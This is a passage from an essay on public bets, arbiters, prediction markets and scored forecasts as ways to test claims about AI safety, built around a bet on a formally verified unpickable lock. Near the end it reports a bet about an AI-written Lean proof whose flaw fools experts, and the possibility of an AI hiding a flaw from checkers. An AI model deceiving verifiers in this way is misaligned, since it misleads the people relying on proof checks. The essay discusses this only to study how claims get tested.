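Smaller developers can say even less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what New York will require every frontier developer to provide when releasing a model: a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these is an estimate of risk, so a small developer that fears liability can publish them all without making any safety claims.

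Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to publish the main assumptions behind its decision to release a model, and what would change that decision. The EU code already calls for something close to this, but signatories can give most of the information to the AI Office without publishing it.

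## Public bets and agreed arbiters

Two people making a bet must first agree on what would count as losing, so they can't stay vague about risk the way a developer that fears a lawsuit can. In 2024, two researchers who disagreed about formal guarantees bet a total of $11,000 on whether anyone could make a lock that is provably impossible to pick by the end of 2026.

### What a bet adds

A bet gives an argument a precise statement, a date, a penalty for being wrong and someone to decide who won. Most arguments in comment threads have none of these. The penalty mainly discourages exaggeration, which is why the economist Alex Tabarrok has called a bet "a tax on bullshit".

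The odds also show something about what each side believes. Suppose someone stakes S to win W and has a probability p of winning. The expected gain is

p·W − (1 − p)·S

which is zero when p = S/(S + W). This is the break-even chance. In the lock bet, Ben Goldhaber staked $1,000 against $10,000 from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, so Goldhaber's break-even chance is 1,000/11,000. That is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Hatfield-Dodds needs to be at least 91 per cent sure of winning.

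Both can expect to gain if they disagree enough. If Goldhaber puts the chance of the lock at 20 per cent, he expects to make $1,200. If Hatfield-Dodds puts it at 2 per cent, he expects to make $780.

By accepting the bet, Goldhaber showed only that he thought the chance was above about 9 per cent. The headline "Researcher bets that an unpickable lock is coming" would be true, but most readers would conclude that he expected the lock to exist. Reports of a bet should therefore include the odds.

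### The lock

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects that could advance provable safety, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically. Hatfield-Dodds replied that either nobody would try to build one, or the attempt would fail in design or manufacture, or someone would pick the lock. He offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one, and called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach".

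Hatfield-Dodds had turned down an invitation to co-author the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, although he supports the research as one approach among several. He argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof moves the difficulty into the world model. A lock is a good test of this because there is so little to model. If nobody can write a sound model of a few pieces of metal and the tools someone might push into them, a sound model of a biology lab is a long way off. Success with a lock would be much weaker evidence about whether the lab can be modelled.

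Goldhaber, who did co-author the proposal, took the bet. They agreed on these terms:

- By the end of 2026 there must be a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically. Otherwise Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- By the same date there must be at least three physical copies of that design. Prototypes of other designs don't count.
- The proof must cover at least 1,000 different keys, though nobody has to cut them all.
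- People who try to pick the lock must have the design in advance.
- Goldhaber wins if, by the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. If anyone succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- The bet is neutral if it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if nobody made a credible attempt to pick one. Each side then gives half its stake to a charity they both accept.
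- Raemon, who works on the forum where they were arguing, settles any dispute. If he is unavailable, the team that runs the forum votes or nominates someone.

Goldhaber questioned the need for three copies, saying that even a single prototype would have been an important experiment. He accepted Hatfield-Dodds's answer that a lock you can make only once is not much use, and that someone might bend a part a few hours into a picking contest.

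The neutral outcome costs Goldhaber $500 and Hatfield-Dodds $5,000, so it is not very neutral. Suppose Goldhaber has only a 1 per cent chance of winning, but there is a 15 per cent chance that somebody makes the locks and no expert bothers with them. Hatfield-Dodds then expects to lose about $10 on the bet, unless he values the gift to charity. He proposed this clause himself, so presumably he thought that outcome unlikely.

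For Goldhaber to win, somebody has to try, the proof has to succeed, three copies have to exist in time, experts have to attack them, and all the experts have to fail. Even if each step has a 62 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 9 per cent chance. Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody tries. He had offered to discuss a bet that would apply only if someone registered an attempt, but the final terms don't include that condition.

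### What counts as picking

A commenter asked the two to define "pick", and whether it would include a custom device that does no damage but works in a way no locksmith would expect. The commenter presumed it would, unless the device was a robot arm that took the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Someone else asked about an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors.

Another commenter thought the bettors should not settle the definition first, because finding a good one is a large part of the project. The arbiter could decide later whether the proof's definition was adequate. The commenter who had raised the question still wanted a loose discussion beforehand, to check that both sides had roughly the same thing in mind. Doing both seems right, since the bettors can't list every method of attack in advance but can try a few odd cases on each other to see whether they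 disagree.

The history of locks suggests that odd cases matter. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs opened two famous English locks in London. One, made by Chubb, had a detector that jammed the lock when someone tampered with it. Stroot (2015) describes how Hobbs deliberately set off and reset the detector repeatedly until he had learned from it how to open the lock. The detector would have helped a burglar even though a proof that it always worked would have been correct.

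The other lock, made by Bramah, had been in the company's shop window for 70 years with a painted challenge to pick it. Hobbs needed about 52 hours over 14 days. Bramah's firm objected to his working conditions, but the arbitrators awarded him the prize of 200 guineas. They had to decide whether an attack that no ordinary thief would attempt still counts, and Raemon may have to decide the same question.

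The 52 hours spent on the Bramah lock is also longer than anyone is likely to spend on one lock at DEF CON. The conference lasts four days, so someone who worked eight hours a day would stop 20 hours short. The bet requires "credible" attempts but sets no minimum effort, so Goldhaber might win if an expert tries for a weekend and fails.

Steve Omohundro, Goldhaber's co-author, responded to the question about the electronic key by saying that any security proof is relative to a specified class of attackers. In ordinary locks, the same parts sense the key's shape and check whether it is right, so a picker can feel which parts are in the correct position. Omohundro suggested separating the two functions so that the part an attacker can reach holds no information about the correct key. This would block the method Hobbs used, but someone would still have to prove that no vibration or sound passes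 from one part to the other.

Raemon said he didn't know the field well and would probably go with a majority vote of his team. He is still a reasonable arbiter, since both sides trust him, but a vote among web developers is a poor way to decide whether a model of a lock is adequate. He could ask a locksmith and a verification expert to advise. Oliver Habryka, who heads the team, strongly attacked the claim about "provably safe" cars, so it would be better if he didn't vote.

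### Where the bet stands

Goldhaber later posted that his probability had fallen below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical devices to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. He handled a losing position well by naming the evidence he had been waiting for and changing his estimate when it did not appear. An estimate just below 10 per cent was still close to his break-even chance, so the bet was not yet clearly a mistake.

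Interest has since moved elsewhere. The newsletter that reported on the bet changed its name from *Progress in GSAI* to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods* (2025) and its focus to computer security, where its author saw more value in easy and uncontroversial work. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) argues for formal methods in software but lists mechanical engineering among the fields where people could exploit any specification.

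The two had announced no settlement by July 2026, and there is no public sign of a verified lock. As of early December 2026, the deadline for making the lock is less than four weeks away, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win. He will deserve to, because he said that perhaps nobody would try, but his win will provide almost no evidence about whether a serious attempt would have worked.

People keep making ordinary locks that they hope are unpickable. Freezenet's *Works By Design 'Unpickable' Lock Picked By Georgia Jim* describes a recent one that an engineer on YouTube made and an expert then picked. The lock would not have counted for the bet because it had no formal proof, but its maker probably learned more from the exchange than anyone has learned about verified locks from the bet.

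### Two bets that never happened

During the debate in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Habryka thought that a reader, Martin Randall, had offered to bet against him. He wrote, "Would love to take your money", and asked Randall to name a third party to judge whether David Manheim's sentence about accidents and sensors was true.

Randall meant to bet on a different sentence, Habryka's statement that RSS "doesn't even mention pedestrians." He had marked it using the forum's feature for attaching reactions to highlighted words, but the highlighting may not have displayed properly. He had also checked an archived copy of Mobileye's website, which mentioned children at a school drop-off zone. If they had agreed to the bet without comparing sentences, both could have won, because Manheim's sentence was false and RSS does mention pedestrians.

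Manheim's sentence was poorly suited to a bet, because an arbiter would have had to interpret "and/or" and decide whether "provable" meant provable in the model or on the road. Habryka could have bet on an event instead, such as whether a named expert could construct a crash in which every car obeyed RSS and every sensor was right. He would have won quickly, because the slippery road example describes such a crash.

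Omohundro refused to bet on the lock or on anything else. He said he was "not into betting" and was claiming that the projects should happen, not that they will.

This is a better reason than it may sound. Suppose he thought a well-funded team had an 80 per cent chance of making the lock, but there was only a 5 per cent chance of anyone funding it. The chance of success would then be 4 per cent, and he should refuse Goldhaber's side of the bet even though he is confident the lock is feasible.

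But Omohundro also wrote that he saw no huge barriers, which is a claim about what would happen if somebody tried. He could have bet on that claim, with the bet called off if nobody tried. Hatfield-Dodds had offered to discuss this kind of bet, and it would have tested their disagreement much better than the bet Hatfield-Dodds made with Goldhaber.

### Who decides

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar of Hewlett-Packard circulated a claimed proof that P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted it but had not checked it in detail. He announced on his blog that he would add $200,000 of his own if the Clay Mathematics Institute gave Deolalikar its $1 million prize for the proof. Other researchers soon found serious gaps, and Aaronson never had to pay.

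Aaronson could only lose money on his offer, so it wasn't a true bet, but it showed readers how sure he was. If he was willing to accept an expected loss of at most $200 to make his point, he must have put the chance of a correct proof at no more than one in 1,000. He didn't need to find an arbiter because the institute already had rules for awarding its prize. People who disagree about a car's safety could similarly bet on whether a regulator will order a recall by a certain date. That bet would be easy to settle, but the outcome would depend partly on how the regulator acts as well as on how safe the car is.

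In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an AI model would be able to draw at least three of five odd scenes correctly in every detail, with ten tries at each. One was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Three months later he announced that he had won, citing pictures from a Google model, with robots in place of the people. Readers objected that details were wrong, and staff at a data-labelling company assessed the pictures and agreed. Alexander, who had judged his own bet too leniently, withdrew his claim. In 2025 the judge named in the bet, the writer Gwern Branwen, ruled that he had won with newer pictures.

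Larger sums make the choice of judges more important. In 2025 traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, staked more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, and they decided that he had not worn a suit. Token holders could vote on questions they had bet on themselves. They also stood to lose a small share of their staked tokens if they voted with the minority, which gave them a reason to vote as they expected others to. The traders who lost could not rule out that the voters had been dishonest, though none of this proves that they were.

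Finding neutral judges can be slow. Saar Wilf, founder of the company Rootclaim, offers to debate its conclusions for $100,000 before judges whom both sides accept. He and the anti-vaccine campaigner Steve Kirsch spent at least a year on choosing judges. Wilf did agree terms with Peter Miller for a debate on whether Covid came from a laboratory. Miller argued that it did not, and in 2024 both judges found for him. Wilf lost the money but did not change his mind.

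A proof checker is impartial and costs almost nothing to run, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. In late 2025 David Budden claimed to have a Lean proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and bet on it with Marcus Hutter and Isaac King. In a Lean forum discussion (Skrivan and Chow, 2026), Tomas Skrivan pointed out that Budden's formal statement was broken, because anyone could satisfy part of it by choosing an empty region of space, and other parts led to a contradiction. Timothy Chow wondered about offering Budden a $1 million bet with Lean as the arbiter, though he thought it might be unethical.

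Lean could confirm Skrivan's contradiction, but not whether Budden's statement described real fluids, which was the question that mattered. *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* (2025), a prediction market on the dispute, had separate outcomes for code that compiles but states the wrong problem, a mathematical error, a bug in Lean, and a proof that mathematicians accept. A market like this can show why a claim failed as well as whether it did.

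Written criteria can also be less clear than the people who wrote them think. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet at even odds that AI would pass no more than one of several milestones by January 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes one milestone as a training run on "hardware that would cost $1bn if purchased through competitive cloud computing vendors". When somebody asked whether a billion-dollar government computer would count, the answer was no, because the condition was about the cost of the run, not the machine. Barnett and Besiroglu may have meant that, but the wording refers to the cost of the hardware.

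### Hanson's case, and how well markets do

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known argument for betting on science in *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995). Researchers get jobs and grants by impressing their colleagues, who may favour fashionable work. A market in bets would instead reward whoever turned out to be right, including outsiders, and its prices would show what informed people believed. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 9 cents implies a chance of roughly 9 per cent.

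Hanson also proposed using a lottery to cover the cost of good judges. Suppose a thorough verdict costs $20,000 and each bet is worth $1,000. A lottery could cancel 99 of every 100 bets and multiply the stakes of the remaining one by 100, so judges would hear a single case worth $100,000. The expected payoffs stay the same, but few people would want their $1,000 bet to become a $100,000 one.

Markets have done fairly well on questions with clear answers. Dreber and colleagues (2015) let psychologists trade on whether 41 published results would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. The market prices were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a survey of the traders beforehand. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls over five American presidential elections, and the market was closer to the final result in 74 per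 cent of cases. However, part of the market's advantage came from the comparison itself, because polls measure how people would vote that day and don't forecast the result.

These results don't carry over easily to claims about AI safety, because elections and replications produce an outcome within months that everyone accepts. Markets are also bad at estimating small probabilities. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a disaster happens within the year trades at 2 cents, and a trader is sure the true chance is one in 1,000. Betting against the disaster ties up 98 cents for a year to earn 2 cents, which may be less than a bank would pay in interest. The trader therefore doesn't bet, the price stays at 2 cents, and a newspaper reports a 2 per cent risk.

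### Forecasts with a score

People can also state probabilities without betting money and have someone score them afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If the lock never appears, a forecast of 9 per cent will score 0.008 and a forecast of 50 per cent will score 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the true chance is q but announces p, the expected score is

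(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. A bet shows only whether someone's probability is above or below the break-even chance, whereas a scored forecast gives the probability itself.

Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods on 261 geopolitical questions, with more than 2,400 volunteers. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the forecasts, but less accurate than an average that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Scored forecasts also need no opponent, so Omohundro could have given his probability that a funded team would succeed without betting against anyone. But a bad score has little consequence for the forecaster unless someone publishes it and others pay attention.

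A developer could attach forecasts to the assumptions behind its safety claims, such as a 3 per cent chance that an outside reviewer will find an unreported break-in within six months. After 100 such forecasts, a reader could check whether about three of the events had happened.

### Where betting fails

Suppose the maker of the warehouse truck puts the chance of a strike within a year at one in a million, and a critic puts it at one in 1,000. The critic stakes $1 to win $30,000 if there is a strike. Both should expect to profit, but the maker will win the bet 99.9 per cent of the time even if the critic is right. A year without a strike is therefore almost no evidence for either estimate. It would take about 3,000 truck-years without a strike for the record to favour the maker's estimate by 20 to one. Brier scores are no better, because after a year without a strike the two forecasts' scores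 differ by only about one millionth of a point.

They would learn more from a bet on something that happens often, such as how many of the next 100 warehouse floors will be too slippery for the brakes to achieve a deceleration of 1 m/s². It would also be safer, since nobody should have a $30,000 bet on whether a person gets hurt.

Bets on catastrophe have a further problem, because nobody could collect afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, stresses in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that some failures allow no second try. When he and the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet in 2017, Caplan paid him $100 up front so that he could collect in time. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The bet is also a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. Someone who needed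 cash might accept it without fearing AI, so it doesn't show much about how likely either man thought catastrophe was.

Karger and colleagues (2023) tried a scoring method for such questions in a forecasting tournament on existential risks. Participants predicted both the risk and one another's forecasts, and the organisers could score the predictions of others' forecasts straight away. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median expert on AI risk gave 3 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The scoring method rewards people for knowing what others think, which helps only if the others know something about the risk.

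Small stakes are a milder weakness of public bets. A thousand dollars is enough to make someone reread the terms, but a researcher whose career depends on a programme has far more to lose by admitting that it has failed. A large stake can also reflect the bettor's wealth more than their confidence.

People can also win a bet for the wrong reason. In *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* (2026), two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will fool experts within a year. Max wins if the proof passes a standard automatic check, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to come to light. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice. Both expect AI to cheat, so they limited the bet to what they disagree about, which is whether the Lean community would catch it quickly.

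They also agreed in advance that a win for Max would show a serious case of misalignment and an urgent need to strengthen Lean. Writing this down beforehand is a good habit, but the conclusion is too strong. A proof whose formal statement is subtly wrong would count as a win for Max, and a well-meaning AI could make that mistake. Thomas, meanwhile, would win if an AI hid a flaw so well that nobody found it within the year, even though both of them should fear that outcome most.

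### A checklist for drafting a bet

- Write out the whole sentence and have both sides confirm it. Habryka and Randall needed only this step.
- Bet on an event that somebody can observe, rather than on whether a statement is "true" or a product is "safe".
- State the odds, and work out each side's break-even chance with the neutral outcomes included.
- Decide what happens if nobody tries. If the question is whether something is possible, call the bet off in that case.
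- Take the word most likely to cause trouble, such as "pick", "suit" or "cause", and test it on a few strange cases. Write down the answers.
- Set a minimum effort for any test that somebody has to fail, in hours and in skill.
- Name an arbiter who has no money on the outcome, a replacement, and the experts they may consult. Agree who pays them.
- Say what evidence the arbiter will use and who has to keep it. A bet about a truck's brakes needs the brake logs.
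- Let neither side declare victory alone, before the deadline or after it.
- Before the bet starts, have each side write what it would conclude from losing. If the answer is "nothing", look for a different bet.
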